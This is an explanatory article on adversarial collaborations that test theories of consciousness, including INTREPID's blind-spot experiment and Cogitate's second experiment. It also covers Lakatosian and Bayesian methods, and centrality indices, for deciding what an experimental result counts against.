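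According to active inference, people look or attend wherever they expect to learn most, and the content of experience can change only through such choices. Robinson and colleagues sum this up as "to see is to look", although shifting attention without moving the eyes also counts. In this theory, these choices are only a necessary condition, so something else may be needed for experience to arise.

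In neurorepresentationalism, conscious perception arises when the brain combines inferences made in small networks with inferences that span different senses and features such as colour and shape. The brain creates a person's sense of space by combining positions relative to the eye, the head and the surroundings with signals about eye and head movements.

Under IIT, an experience is identical to the cause-effect structure of its substrate, and no internal model corrects for oddities in the brain's wiring, so different wiring should mean a different experience. All three camps accept that looking and attending affect what people experience, but only active inference makes them essential to any change in experience.

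Members of the three camps set out these differences together in *Integrated information and predictive processing theories of consciousness* (Corcoran, Haun and colleagues, 2025). They compare what each theory is meant to explain, what kind of explanation it offers and which methods its proponents favour. They also discuss which predictions concern a theory's core and which depend on auxiliary assumptions.

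### Why the blind spot matters

Each eye has a blind spot where the optic nerve leaves the retina. People rarely notice it because the other eye sees that part of the scene, and the brain fills the gap when the other eye is shut. The patch of early visual cortex that represents one eye's blind spot receives no direct input from that eye, but it is still connected to neighbouring and higher areas.

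IIT's proponents attribute the feeling of spatial extension to grid-like networks. Early visual cortex plausibly contains such a network, because neighbouring neurons there respond to neighbouring places in view. The blind-spot region has different connections and, for the blind eye, less cortex. In *Protocol for investigating the warping of spatial experience across the blind spot* (2026), Abbatecola, ’t Hart and colleagues therefore take IIT to predict that this region will feel smaller.

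Participants judge dots and shapes that all lie outside the blind spot, so this distortion would not depend on neurons in the blind-spot region responding to them. According to IIT, silent neurons contribute to an experience through the effects they could have on one another. Few theories would predict a distortion from connections alone, so the test is much more specific to IIT than a search for activity at the back of the brain.

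The other two camps expect the brain's internal model to compensate. Active inference predicts that people will judge distances accurately on average but less consistently, because the brain samples that region less well. Pennartz's side expects the brain to estimate a distance mainly from the intact surroundings, although incomplete information from the blind spot might shrink the estimate slightly. Each side recorded its confidence, shown here in brackets.

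| Judgement | IIT | Neurorepresentationalism | Active inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apparent size of space, blind eye | Smaller (medium) | Unchanged or slightly smaller (high) | Unchanged (medium) |
| Apparent size of space, other eye | Smaller (low) | Unchanged (medium) | Unchanged (high) |
| Consistency of judgements, blind eye | Lower (medium) | Unchanged or slightly lower (medium) | Lower (medium) |
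| Consistency of judgements, other eye | Unchanged (medium) | Unchanged (medium) | Unchanged (medium) |

IIT's proponents expect some shrinkage through the other eye because people normally experience the two eyes' views as a single space. They base their prediction about consistency on general reasoning about perceptual decisions, not on IIT.

### How the experiment measures distortion

Laboratories in Glasgow and Toronto are running three tasks, with 32 participants planned for each. Participants sit 57 centimetres from a screen, so that one centimetre on the screen spans about one degree of visual angle. They wear glasses with one red and one green lens, so the researchers can show a stimulus to only one eye while both are open.

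The researchers first map the blind spot by moving a small dot sideways until the participant says it has vanished, then enlarging it until an edge reappears. During the tasks, an eye tracker cancels any trial in which the participant's gaze strays more than about two centimetres from the centre. The researchers also show a patch exactly where the blind spot should be. A participant who sees it knows that their gaze has slipped and cancels the trial.

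In the distance task, participants see two pairs of dots and report which pair is closer together. The target pair has a fixed spacing and either spans the blind spot or lies above or below it. The dots sit about two centimetres beyond the blind spot's edges to avoid triggering the brain's filling-in. The comparison pair never spans the blind spot. If the participant judges the target pair to be closer together, the comparison pair is half a centimetre narrower on the next trial, and otherwise it is half a centimetre wider. Its spacing gradually settles around the value at which the two pairs look equally spaced.

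The invented numbers below show how this would reveal a distortion. The target dots are always 10 centimetres apart, and each entry gives the comparison spacing that looks the same.

| Position of target pair | Blind eye | Other eye |
|---|---|---|
| Across the blind spot | 9.4 cm | 9.8 cm |
| Above or below it | 10.0 cm | 10.0 cm |
| Difference | −0.6 cm | −0.2 cm |

Here the space across the blind spot looks 0.6 centimetres shorter through the eye that is blind there. It also looks 0.2 centimetres shorter through the other eye, which sees that place normally, perhaps because people judge distances differently there. The blind spot itself therefore accounts for 0.4 centimetres of the distortion. Abbatecola and colleagues estimate such biases with a statistical model that also measures how consistent people's answers are.

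In the second task, participants adjust a circle at the centre of their gaze until it looks as large as one drawn around the blind spot. In the third, a dot jumps through four positions beside the blind spot, and they report which way its path curves. Warped space could make a straight path look bent.

### What the blind-spot results could settle

Large shrinkage would favour IIT, and no shrinkage would favour its two rivals. Small shrinkage would be hard to interpret, because IIT's proponents did not say how much they expected and neurorepresentationalism allows for a "modest" amount. The protocol defines modest as just reaching statistical significance. Significance depends on the number of participants as well as the size of the effect, so the same amount of shrinkage could be significant with 100 people but not with 32.

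IIT's low-confidence prediction for the other eye causes a further problem. If space looked equally small through both eyes, both of IIT's predictions about size would be correct, but comparing the eyes would no longer help to separate the effect of the blind spot from the effect of testing at a different place on the screen.

Earlier evidence points towards compensation. In the 1990s, Srimant Tripathy, who is now on the INTREPID team, and his colleagues measured perceived length and alignment across the blind spot and found little or no distortion. Those experiments tested whether the visual system stitches the edges of the gap together, and the new tasks are designed more carefully to avoid filling-in. Still, a large distortion would be surprising, so it would be good evidence for IIT.

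If the experiment finds no distortion, IIT's proponents could keep the theory's core by giving up the assumption that early visual cortex is part of the substrate of consciousness. They could also argue that people have learned to correct their judgements while their experience remains distorted. This argument would be hard to test, because the experiment measures experience only through those judgements.

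Abbatecola and colleagues finished piloting in January 2024 and expected results by the end of 2025. They were still collecting data when they wrote the protocol, which was published in January 2026, and they do not seem to have published results by October of that year.

### Damaged cortex and vanishing targets

*Protocol for measuring the effects of cortical scotoma on visual space perception*, by Frank, Moratti and colleagues, proposes a related study of people who are blind in part of their visual field because of damage to early visual cortex. These patients would judge distances that cross the blind region. The study involves the same three theories, and IIT again predicts that the space will look smaller. The damage removes some of the cortex that IIT's prediction relies on, so it might produce a larger effect than the blind spot does. But lesions differ between patients, and some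 brains may have partly adapted.

A third experiment mainly tests active inference, using an illusion called motion-induced blindness, in which a stationary target at the edge of view seems to disappear when a pattern moves around it. In the active condition, participants look towards the place where the target vanished. In the passive condition, they keep their eyes still while the researchers move the display to reproduce how the image moved across the eye in an active trial. The eye receives the same input in both conditions, but participants choose to look only in the active one.

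Participants press a button when the target reappears, and the active inference account predicts that it will reappear sooner in the active condition. A second version adds a mask, timed so that people in the passive condition miss the target. Active inference predicts that people who move their eyes will still see the target.

Robinson and colleagues say that finding no difference, or a difference in the opposite direction, would be strong evidence against active inference. A difference in the predicted direction would be weaker evidence for it, because the other two camps also expect either that result or no effect, though less confidently.

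The experiment also doesn't directly test whether active inference is necessary for a change in experience, only whether reducing it slows such changes. Robinson and colleagues suspect that removing all active inference, which includes even covert shifts of attention, would make a person unconscious. If the passive condition makes no difference, proponents of active inference could say that participants were still shifting their attention covertly. The researchers are recording tiny eye movements, pupil size and heart activity, which should help them assess this.

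Robinson and colleagues acknowledge that each experiment bears mainly on one theory and ask readers not to judge until all the results are in. The consortium plans to combine the results using a Bayesian scoring scheme that accounts for each side's stated confidence.

### Cogitate's second experiment

The first Cogitate experiment showed pictures that everybody could see, so it couldn't compare conscious with unconscious processing. For the second, Melloni and colleagues designed a video game that distracts people enough that they miss some of the pictures. Players catch falling discs of one colour and avoid those of another, while a face or an object occasionally appears in the background for half a second, fading during the second half of that time. The image is large and clear, so any failure to see it comes from inattention.

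The game pauses occasionally, an arrow points to a location, and the player reports whether a picture had just appeared there. Some arrows point to places where nothing appeared, which helps identify players who say yes too readily. In another condition, the same people watch a replay of the game and look for the pictures, pressing a button for faces but not objects, or the reverse. The researchers can then compare pictures that people saw under quite different task demands.

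Melloni and colleagues planned to screen players with 50 probes, 40 of them after a picture. They would exclude anyone who saw fewer than 5 or more than 32 of the 40 pictures, because the analysis needs enough seen and unseen pictures from each person.

| Question | GNWT | IIT |
|---|---|---|
| Where can a classifier read what the person saw? | Prefrontal cortex, about 0.3 to 0.5 seconds after the picture appears | Best from the posterior cortex |
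| When does activity differ between seen and unseen pictures? | Mainly after 0.25 seconds, in prefrontal areas | No prediction |
| Which areas synchronise when a person sees a picture? | Prefrontal cortex with face or object areas | Face or object areas with early visual areas |
| What brain state beforehand favours seeing it? | Less prefrontal activity | More excitable or more synchronised posterior areas |

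The two sides' views are compatible on some questions. For example, a quiet prefrontal cortex and an excitable posterior cortex could both help people notice a picture.

Cogitate later registered separate plans for the fMRI and MEG parts, according to the history of the project by Ferrante and colleagues. The Cogitate Consortium's *Overview of COGITATE* reports that both experiments were performed, and the consortium's *Data Bundles* offers 891 gigabytes of MEG, behavioural and eye-tracking data from the second experiment. However, the publication list on ARC-COGITATE included no results paper for that experiment in July 2026.

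The main public finding comes from a May 2026 conference poster by Pitts, Belonosov and colleagues, *Two stages of processing for visual awareness*. The team recorded electrical activity at the scalp alongside MEG, and asked players for a report on only a third of the trials. On those trials, scalp activity differed between seen and unseen pictures at three stages.

| Time after the picture appeared | Difference between seen and unseen pictures | Also present without a report? |
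|---|---|---|
| About 0.22–0.27 s | A negative wave, the visual awareness negativity | Yes |
| About 0.32–0.55 s | A negative wave over the front and centre of the head, with a positive one over the back | Yes |
| About 0.8–1.0 s | The P3b, a late component of the P300 | No |

Pitts and colleagues trained a classifier on the reported trials and used it to label the unreported ones as seen or unseen. The P3b did not appear on the unreported trials. On reported trials, it came 0.3 to 0.5 seconds after the question, so it probably reflects answering rather than seeing. This supports the doubts that GNWT's proponents already had about the P300 as a marker of consciousness.

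The presence of the two earlier waves is less informative. The classifier probably relied on them to label trials "seen", in which case they would appear in the average for those trials almost automatically.

The poster gives little support to either theory. The second stage overlaps with GNWT's window for ignition, but a signal over the front of the head may not come from the prefrontal cortex, and there was a matching signal over the back. The first stage begins 30 milliseconds before the 0.25 seconds at which GNWT's proponents expect responses to seen and unseen pictures to diverge, but that gap is too small to be strong evidence.

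The second experiment also can't revisit the most serious failure in the first, the missing prefrontal response when a picture vanished. Its background pictures last only half a second and fade gradually, so they have no clear moment of disappearance. The experiment can still retest the two sides' predictions about synchrony.

### Monkeys, and theories without a representative

Denser recordings would most improve the test of synchrony, because the first experiment had few electrodes in V1 and V2. The monkey collaboration that IIT's proponents have pointed to could cover the areas the theories disagree about, and its single-neuron recordings could test Dehaene's explanation for the missing prefrontal detail.

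Monkey experiments have their own problems. Monkeys can't describe what they experience, and researchers usually train them with rewards, which may make every picture matter to the animal. Proponents could also dispute which parts of a monkey's prefrontal cortex correspond to the human areas in their predictions. A lasting pattern of synchrony in monkeys would support IIT, but a failure to find one would be open to these objections.

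No theory lead in Cogitate or INTREPID represents higher-order theories or recurrent processing theory. The results can still affect these theories, because they share some predictions with GNWT or IIT. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* argues that such a test counts against a type of prediction, whichever theory makes it. But higher-order theorists never agreed that the first experiment was a fair test of prefrontal content, so they are as free to reject the result as the signatories of the 2023 letter were. Robinson and colleagues accept that we may learn little from INTREPID's results about theories outside the project.

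### A collaboration without an experiment

Some disputes about consciousness are conceptual. No brain scan would settle whether experience is identical to a cause-effect structure, for instance. For such cases, the philosopher Kelvin McQueen and the physicist Markus Müller have proposed a procedure that replaces the experiment with supervised argument. McQueen and Müller (2026), in *Theoretical adversarial collaboration*, assign one person to be the theory's advocate and another to be its critic, and set out five steps:

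1. They agree on where the theory is weakest and what kind of argument would change their minds.
2. The critic writes the strongest version of the theory in their own words, practises defending it, and lets the advocate correct any mistakes.
3. The critic develops objections, and the advocate checks that each one addresses the theory as agreed.
4. The advocate answers using only ideas already in the published theory, and the two repeat the third and fourth steps as needed.
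5. Either the critic concedes that a new and non-obvious argument meets the objection, or the advocate concedes that the theory needs revising.

The collaboration produces a publishable result only if it reaches one of the two concessions. An objection doesn't count as progress if the advocate can easily answer it from existing papers. A neutral mediator is optional.

McQueen and Müller based the procedure on two of their own disputes, swapping roles between them. The first concerned a proposal by McQueen and David Chalmers that consciousness causes collapse, the change in which a quantum system in a combination of several states settles into one. The proposal uses IIT to measure consciousness. Müller questioned whether the idea was as testable as McQueen claimed. With the physicist Ian Durham as mediator, they worked through a very small model and found that collapse could depend on differences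 in the *quality* of experience only if they added a surprisingly large number of terms to the equations. This doesn't refute the proposal, but its supporters would need to justify the extra terms.

In the second dispute, Müller defended his own theory, Algorithmic Idealism, which McQueen and Müller (2026), in *Realism about the external world*, describe in detail. Most people assume that a physical world exists and that observers are part of it. Müller instead starts from "self states", which are patterns containing everything about a person at one moment. One self state follows another by chance, and the physical world emerges as a regularity in the sequence. In the simplest version, a self state *x* is a string of zeros and ones, and the next state adds one more digit, *b*:

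P(b | x) = P(xb) / P(x)

Here P is higher for strings that a short computer program can produce, so after a long run of alternating zeros and ones that ends in a one, the next digit is much more likely to be a zero than a one.

The theory is meant to solve puzzles such as the Boltzmann brain problem. If the universe is large enough, random fluctuations will somewhere produce exact copies of your brain, and it is unclear what you should expect to happen next. In Müller's theory, the answer depends only on your current self state, so the number of copies makes no difference. McQueen objected to both the general framework and this solution. Müller developed the theory further in response, and the two leave readers to judge whether it now meets the objections.

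These two cases show that the procedure can produce specific results, but they are weak evidence that it would work for others. The same two people took part in both, and the template partly came out of those cases. The disputants also decide whether an argument is new enough, and both get a paper if they decide it is.

The procedure might be most useful before an experiment. After Cogitate's first test, nobody could tell whether IIT's prediction about synchrony was limited to the gamma range. If a GNWT supporter had been required to write out IIT's prediction in full and get Tononi's approval before the test, the two sides would probably have noticed the ambiguity.

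### Which weaknesses the new projects repair

| Weakness of the first test | Cogitate's second experiment | INTREPID |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers assumed what participants experienced | Asks whether people saw the picture on a third of trials | Measures how space looks and when a target reappears |
| Few electrodes in key areas | MEG and fMRI cover these areas, less precisely than electrodes | The blind-spot and vanishing-target tests need no brain recordings |
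| Tested brain areas and timing, not cores | Still tests these | Tests IIT's account of space, assuming a role for early visual cortex |
| No formula for combining results | None in the published protocol | A Bayesian scheme that uses each side's confidence |
| Some predictions were ambiguous | Separate registrations for fMRI and MEG | Directions are clear, but sizes are missing |

INTREPID makes the bigger changes. Its blind-spot test comes closer to IIT's distinctive claims than anything in the first experiment, and its researchers can measure the predicted effect directly instead of inferring it from brain signals. The test should also be easier to repeat, because it needs an eye tracker and coloured glasses instead of surgical patients.

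Its main new weakness is the lack of a predicted size for the distortion. IIT's proponents could have predicted, for example, that space across the blind spot would look at least 5 per cent shorter. Without such a figure, the two sides may argue over whether a 1 per cent distortion supports IIT or neurorepresentationalism.

INTREPID also separates the theories' supporters from the data less strictly than Cogitate did. Abbatecola and colleagues cite Jakob Hohwy's work as a source for active inference, and Hohwy is at Monash University, where one of the two laboratories is testing that theory. Robinson and colleagues describe the other laboratory, in Jena, as impartial to the outcome. Each laboratory will run its own analysis under a committee's oversight, so a result that appears only at Monash should be easy to spot. The theory leads will also help check the blind-spot analyses, whereas Cogitate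 credited no proponent with data analysis in its first experiment.

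## Rules for deciding what a result counts against

After Cogitate's first experiment, IIT's proponents blamed the missing synchrony on the electrodes, and Dehaene blamed the missing prefrontal response on participants' wandering minds. Proponents of almost any theory could find a similar explanation, because a theory's core predicts nothing about brain recordings until somebody adds auxiliary assumptions:

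core + auxiliary assumptions → prediction

A prediction depends on a theory's core and on additional assumptions. If the prediction fails, at least one of these claims is false, but logic alone does not identify which. Philosophers call this the Duhem–Quine problem. IIT's synchrony prediction depends on the theory's core and at least four assumptions: that phi peaks in the posterior cortex, that integration there shows up as synchrony, that the synchrony occurs at the frequencies analysed, and that the instruments can detect it. If the prediction fails, these five claims can be true or false in 31 possible combinations, and the core is true in 15 of them.

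Credit is as hard to assign as blame, because proponents can treat a success as support for the whole theory and blame a failure on a single assumption. Ferrante and colleagues called for a quantitative framework to deal with such problems, and several researchers, including two of Cogitate's leaders, have worked on parts of one.

### A core and its protective belt

The consortium borrowed its approach from Lakatos, who observed that scientists usually respond to a failed prediction by revising their auxiliary assumptions and keeping the theory's core. He called the assumptions a protective belt and the resulting series of theories a research programme. He thought protecting a core is reasonable as long as the revisions lead to new testable predictions and some of those come true. He called a programme progressive if it meets both conditions and degenerating if it fails either. He thought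 only a better programme, never a single experiment, could displace even a degenerating one.

The consortium gave failures more weight than successes and declined to name a winner. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* describes this approach as soft falsification.

Negro (2024), in *(Dis)confirming theories of consciousness and their predictions*, develops Lakatos's ideas into a way of judging particular experiments. He rejects the popular picture of an adversarial collaboration as a race in which each experiment eliminates a theory. Elimination would require what the philosopher Deborah Mayo calls a severe test, whose result would be very probable if the hypothesis were true and very improbable if it were false. For example, in 1919 two expeditions measured how far starlight bends as it passes the sun. Einstein's theory predicted 1.75 arc seconds and Newton's predicted 0.87. The expeditions measured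 1.98 and 1.61, which would have been unlikely if Einstein had been wrong.

Cogitate's tests were not severe in this sense. Higher-order and recurrent processing theories make some of the same predictions as GNWT and IIT, so the successes were fairly likely even if GNWT or IIT is false.

Mayo, in *Severity and adversarial collaborations*, welcomes the link that other researchers have drawn between severe testing and adversarial collaboration. They argue that each side will be strongly motivated to test the other's predictions. But that motive applies only to rivals who take part. Neither Dehaene nor Tononi had much reason to ask whether a third theory made the same predictions.

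Negro still considers the experiment informative because both sides have to revise something. He counts both programmes as progressive for now, since their proponents' explanations lead to new tests. For example, if IIT's prediction failed because there were too few electrodes, using more should reveal the synchrony.

The first of Lakatos's two conditions, that an excuse produce a new testable prediction, is very easy to meet when the excuse blames an instrument. Such an excuse almost always implies that a better instrument would find the effect. The second condition, that some of the new predictions come true, is harder to meet, and checking it requires new data, such as the recordings from monkeys.

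Lakatos's approach also doesn't specify when to abandon a programme, and Negro accepts that this decision depends partly on social and practical considerations. *Methodological issues in consciousness research*, a 2025 paper, adds that joint projects take years, are expensive and cover only a few of the more than two dozen theories in the field. Testing every pair among 24 theories would take 276 experiments, and researchers would still need a way to weigh the results against one another.

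### What makes a prediction informative

Negro suggests judging a prediction by its novelty, its closeness to the theory's core and its boldness.

On novelty, he borrows an image from the philosopher Robert Nozick. One archer hits a bullseye, while another hits a blank wall and paints the bullseye around the arrow. Theorists resemble the second archer when they build a theory to fit facts they already have. But known facts can still support a theory that wasn't built to fit them. Astronomers knew about an oddity in Mercury's orbit long before Einstein explained it, and the explanation still counted in his favour because he had not built his theory for that purpose.

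On this view, a single fact can support two theories to different degrees. People remain conscious without a cerebellum, and both IIT and recurrent processing theory can explain why. IIT's proponents often present this as a fact that any theory must explain, which suggests that it helped to shape IIT. Recurrent processing theory can explain it because connections in the cerebellum mostly run one way, but the theory's supporters did not start from the fact that people can be conscious without a cerebellum. That fact therefore supports recurrent processing theory more than it supports IIT.

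The psychologist George Sperling briefly showed people a grid of letters. They could report only four or five letters from the whole grid, but almost all of any row that he cued just after the grid vanished. This finding helped motivate recurrent processing theory, while integrated information theory accommodates it without having been designed to. Judging whether a result is novel for a theory therefore requires a history of that theory, which its proponents may remember selectively.

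The more assumptions a theorist needs to reach a prediction, the further it is from the theory's core and the less its result should affect the theory. For GNWT, Negro places the claim about broadcasting at the centre, the claim that long-range neurons carry out the broadcast further out, and the claim about the prefrontal cortex further out still. For IIT, he places the axioms, the postulates and the identity of consciousness with integrated information at the centre, followed by the specific formula for phi and then the claim that anatomy favours the posterior cortex.

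Negro draws the boundary between IIT's core and its protective belt in a different place from Ferrante and colleagues, who treat the theory's mathematics as its core. Proponents have changed the formula for phi several times. Negro would call each change an adjustment to the belt, but by Ferrante and colleagues' definition each would count as a change to the core. A rule about protecting a theory's core cannot work until the parties agree on what the core contains.

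A prediction is bold if few rival theories share it. Negro's example is IIT's claim that neurons contribute to experience even when silent, as long as they are able to fire. A prediction can be precise without being bold. A forecast of sun and wind is more precise than a forecast of sun, but getting it right is little evidence for one weather model if every other model made the same forecast.

Negro rates all three of Cogitate's main predictions as novel, far from the theories' core claims and not very bold, so he thinks the experiment had a limited effect on either theory. By the same criteria, INTREPID's blind-spot test should count for more because it is more specific to IIT. Negro leaves open how to measure these qualities or weigh them against each other. His criteria can be used to rank experiments, but not to decide how far anyone should change their mind after a result.

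### How far a null result should move anyone

Corcoran, Hohwy and Friston (2023), in *Accelerating Scientific Progress Through Bayesian Adversarial Collaboration*, argue that too narrow a concern with falsification has held adversarial collaboration back. They want researchers to score theories by how well they predict the data and to add up the evidence over many studies, including studies that settle nothing by themselves. The basic rule is Bayes' theorem, here written for two theories, A and B, and some data, D:

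P(A | D) / P(B | D) = P(A) / P(B) × P(D | A) / P(D | B)

The last fraction is a Bayes factor, here comparing two theories rather than the presence and absence of an effect. Bayes factors from independent experiments multiply, so if one experiment favours A by 3 to 1 and another favours B by 2 to 1, together they favour A by 1.5 to 1.

Auxiliary assumptions enter the calculation as probabilities. If the recording may or may not be good enough to detect an effect, then:

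P(D | A) = P(D | A, adequate) × P(adequate) + P(D | A, inadequate) × P(inadequate)

Suppose that theory A implies a lasting pattern of synchrony and theory B does not. With an adequate recording, the invented probability of a null result is 0.1 under A and 0.7 under B. With an inadequate recording, it is 0.9 under both. If everyone gives the recording a 0.9 chance of being adequate, the probability of a null result is:

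Under A: 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18

Under B: 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.72

| Chance that the recording is adequate | Null result under A | Null result under B | The null favours B by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.72 | 4 to 1 |
| 0.3 | 0.66 | 0.84 | About 1.3 to 1 |

The same null result is fairly strong evidence against A or almost no evidence, depending on how well people thought the recording could detect the effect. Much of the quarrel over IIT's synchrony prediction is about whether the recordings could have detected the synchrony.

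A null result should also make a believer in A less confident in the recording. Under A, the 0.18 probability of a null result is the sum of 0.09 from adequate recordings and 0.09 from inadequate ones, so someone certain of A should lower the probability that the recording was adequate from 0.9 to 0.5. Someone certain of B should lower it only to 0.875, because B makes null results likely even when the recording is adequate. Blaming the electrodes after a null result can therefore be rational, and Chis-Ciure reports that Corcoran and colleagues accept this.

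But the believer in A cannot then put the new figure of 0.5 back into the first calculation, which has to use the chance of adequacy people held before they saw the result. Using 0.5 would count the null result twice, once to discredit the recording and again to excuse the theory, and would shrink the evidence against A from 4 to 1 down to 1.6 to 1. Nobody asked IIT's proponents for their earlier figure, so readers cannot tell how much of the proponents' doubt about the electrodes came from the null result.

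In this example, repeating the test with the same equipment would add little. One null result favours B by 4 to 1. If the second recording is adequate exactly when the first was, two null results favour B by 5.8 to 1. If the second recording uses a new instrument with an independent 0.9 chance of being adequate, two null results favour B by 16 to 1.

Under this scheme, a precise theory can gain more support than a vague one, but it also risks losing more. Suppose an experiment has ten possible outcomes. A vague theory gives each a probability of 0.1, while a precise theory gives one outcome 0.55 and the others 0.05 each. If the favoured outcome occurs, the data support the precise theory over the vague one by 5.5 to 1. If any other outcome occurs, they support the vague theory by 2 to 1.

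INTREPID, whose team includes Friston and Hohwy, comes closest to working this way. Abbatecola and colleagues have published simulated results of the blind-spot experiments for each theory, so readers can see what kind of result would fit each one. But a simulation has to assume a size for the distortion, and IIT's proponents have not committed to one.

Not every theory in a joint test can supply firm probabilities. Robinson and colleagues explain that a theory needs extra assumptions to produce a prediction when the experiment does not directly address it, so its proponents have little confidence in that prediction. They also say that looking for an experiment on which every theory has a prediction can lead teams to compromise on peripheral questions. A Bayesian score would reflect the low confidence, but the experiment would still be testing a peripheral question.

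### Peripheral and most important at once

Other tools map which parts of a theory a prediction or measurement bears on. *A measure centrality index for systematic empirical comparison of consciousness theories* (Chis-Ciure, Melloni and Northoff, 2024) sorts measurements by what would have to change if a prediction using them failed.

| Level | If the prediction fails |
|---|---|
| Orthogonal | Nothing changes, because the measurement lies outside the theory |
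| Peripheral | Proponents adjust an auxiliary assumption |
| Mantle | Proponents may need to revise the theory substantially, but keep its framework |
| Core | Proponents may need a new theory |

Chis-Ciure and colleagues applied the index to GNWT, IIT and the temporospatial theory of consciousness. They concluded that researchers can fairly compare the three theories on certain measurements, such as Lempel-Ziv complexity (how hard a signal is to compress). They found comparisons by brain area more problematic, because the same area can matter much more to one theory than to another. Cogitate's first experiment relied heavily on such comparisons.

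The preprint *Prediction maps as a gateway to better understand and test scientific theories* (Negro, Elbaz and colleagues, 2026) replaces the four levels with numerical scores. It represents a theory as a network, with a node for each claim or prediction and a link wherever one holds because of another. It uses standard measures from network analysis to score how central each prediction is. Mudrik is a co-author, and the team has built an online platform where researchers can map their own theories.

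The importance assigned to the synchrony prediction depends heavily on the chosen score. In 2024, Negro called all three Cogitate predictions "quite peripheral". In the 2026 map of IIT, lasting synchrony in the posterior cortex has the highest score of any neural prediction, 0.049 on a measure called PageRank. Negro and colleagues conclude that it is the most important prediction in the map to test.

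The two verdicts are compatible because they are based on different measures. Negro's 2024 criterion was distance from the core. PageRank, which Google's founders devised for web pages, gives a node a high score when many other nodes, or important ones, link to it. A small invented map shows how these measures can diverge. In it, the core leads directly to one prediction and to three further claims, and a second prediction depends on all three claims. The PageRank scores assume the usual setting, in which 85 per cent of a node's score passes along its links.

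| Part of the map | Steps from the core | PageRank |
|---|---|---|
| Core | 0 | 0.10 |
| Each of the three further claims | 1 | 0.12 |
| Prediction drawn straight from the core | 1 | 0.12 |
| Prediction that needs all three claims | 2 | 0.41 |

The prediction furthest from the core has by far the highest score, and the core has the lowest. A prediction that draws on many assumptions can rank highly because so many claims lead to it, but its failure is hard to interpret because any of those claims could be at fault. IIT's synchrony prediction also relies on several assumptions, which may be why it did well on one measure and badly on the other. It also came top in a comparison with only other neural predictions.

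According to Chis-Ciure, Negro and colleagues warn that the scores depend on how they reconstructed the theory and that the maps leave out some auxiliary assumptions. Chis-Ciure's more basic objection is that even a perfect map would show only how a theory's claims fit together. He cites work by Grim and colleagues, who modelled theories as networks of probabilities and found that two networks can have the same structure but differ in which claim has the most influence when evidence arrives.

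### Credit only where a failure would have counted

Chis-Ciure illustrates the gap with two imaginary camps that hold the same theory, make the same predictions and run the same experiment. One camp counts a success for the theory's proposal about the brain and a failure against it. The other credits a success to the theory's mathematical core but blames any failure on the statistical measure. Their maps are identical, so any score would be the same for both, even though the second camp's rules allow its core to gain support but never lose it.

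His remedy, the Reach Principle, is that a success supports a claim only if the matching failure would have counted against that claim or one at least as deep. The deeper a claim is, the more of the theory's identity would be lost by giving it up. Giving up a particular measure of synchrony would leave IIT much as it was, while giving up integrated information would end it. Researchers have to decide what each outcome would count against before they know the result, and use the same rival theory and background assumptions to judge both success and failure.

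Part of the argument is a short proof. Let E be a favourable result, K the claim that wants credit for it and H the rival claim. If E supports K over H, then E is more probable under K:

P(E | K) > P(E | H)

Under each claim, the probabilities of E and of every other outcome add up to 1. Therefore:

P(not E | K) = 1 − P(E | K) < 1 − P(E | H) = P(not E | H)

The results other than E, taken together, are then less probable under K, so failing to get E counts against K. In the synchrony example, with a 0.9 chance of an adequate recording, the probability of finding the synchrony is 0.82 under A and 0.28 under B. The probability of a null result is 0.18 under A and 0.72 under B. The difference between A and B is 0.54 for both outcomes, in opposite directions, because the probabilities of the two outcomes sum to 1 under both A and B.

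The proof is sound, but it does not establish the whole principle. It applies only to claims that assign probabilities to results, and the cores of GNWT and IIT assign none to brain recordings. It also shows only that some outcome must count against K, not that anyone could recognise that outcome or has the equipment to observe it.

For public claims about theories without such probabilities, Chis-Ciure adds the norm that what a test is about should not change with its result. If an experiment's success would have counted as a test of a theory's core, its failure must count as one too. People can reject this norm without contradicting themselves, but they would have to explain why the experiment tests the core only if it succeeds.

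Under this principle, Dehaene cannot count the prefrontal response to a picture's appearance as support for the workspace account itself, because the plan listed no result that would have counted against that account. For a similar reason, IIT's success on its non-critical decoding prediction gives the theory little support.

### The synchrony prediction under the rule

Chis-Ciure applies his framework to the synchrony prediction, which both theories failed on the registered measure. IIT's failure counts at most against its proposal about the posterior cortex, and against nothing if the data were too poor.

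So the two sides agree about which claim was at stake and disagree only about the quality of the data. But the registration set pass and fail criteria without saying which part of the theory either outcome would affect. If synchrony had lasted, IIT's proponents could have claimed support for the whole theory rather than just that claim. Chis-Ciure does not accuse anyone of carelessness, since researchers had no established way of recording such links between outcomes and parts of a theory.

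He cannot calculate exactly how much of the theory a success would have supported, partly because the registration left the frequency range unclear.

His solution is for researchers to register a table, which he calls the Measure Centrality Index 2.0. It lists every possible outcome, what each would count against and what the proponents have agreed to change if it occurs. An invented version for the next test of IIT's prediction might look like this:

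| Outcome | What it would count against | What IIT's proponents would change |
|---|---|---|
| Synchrony lasts, in the registered frequency range | Nothing in IIT | Nothing |
| Synchrony lasts, but only at other frequencies | The claim about frequency | Name the new range and test it on new data |
| Synchrony does not last, and enough electrodes lie in V1 and V2 | The proposal about the posterior cortex | Give up lasting synchrony as a sign of consciousness |
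| Too few electrodes lie in V1 and V2 | Nothing | Nothing, but collect more data |

A failure in this table would count against the proposal about the posterior cortex at most, not the mathematical core, so the success in the top row could support that proposal but not the core. If the proponents wanted support for the core, they would have to add an outcome that would count against it.

The proponents could still revise the theory afterwards. If they moved the prediction to lower frequencies, they would have a new version to test on new data. The old version's failure would stay on the record, and earlier support would carry over only to the parts that had not changed. Similarly, GNWT's favourable results on the exploratory connectivity measure can motivate its next prediction but cannot replace the one that failed.

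### When a failure should count for less

A Bayesian can object that success and failure should not always affect the same claim. Someone may have good reasons to trust a theory's core but weak reasons to trust an electrode array, so a failure should mostly reduce their trust in the array. Suppose a researcher in the synchrony example begins 99 per cent sure of theory A and 90 per cent sure that the recording is adequate. After a null result, Bayes' theorem implies that she should still be 96 per cent sure of A but only 51 per cent sure of the recording. On this view, a rule that makes her give up A would favour brittle theories over well-supported ones.

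A success can also be stronger evidence than a failure, because poor equipment often misses a real effect but seldom produces a false one. If the recording has only a 0.3 chance of being adequate, finding the synchrony favours A by about 2.1 to 1, while missing it favours B by only 1.3 to 1.

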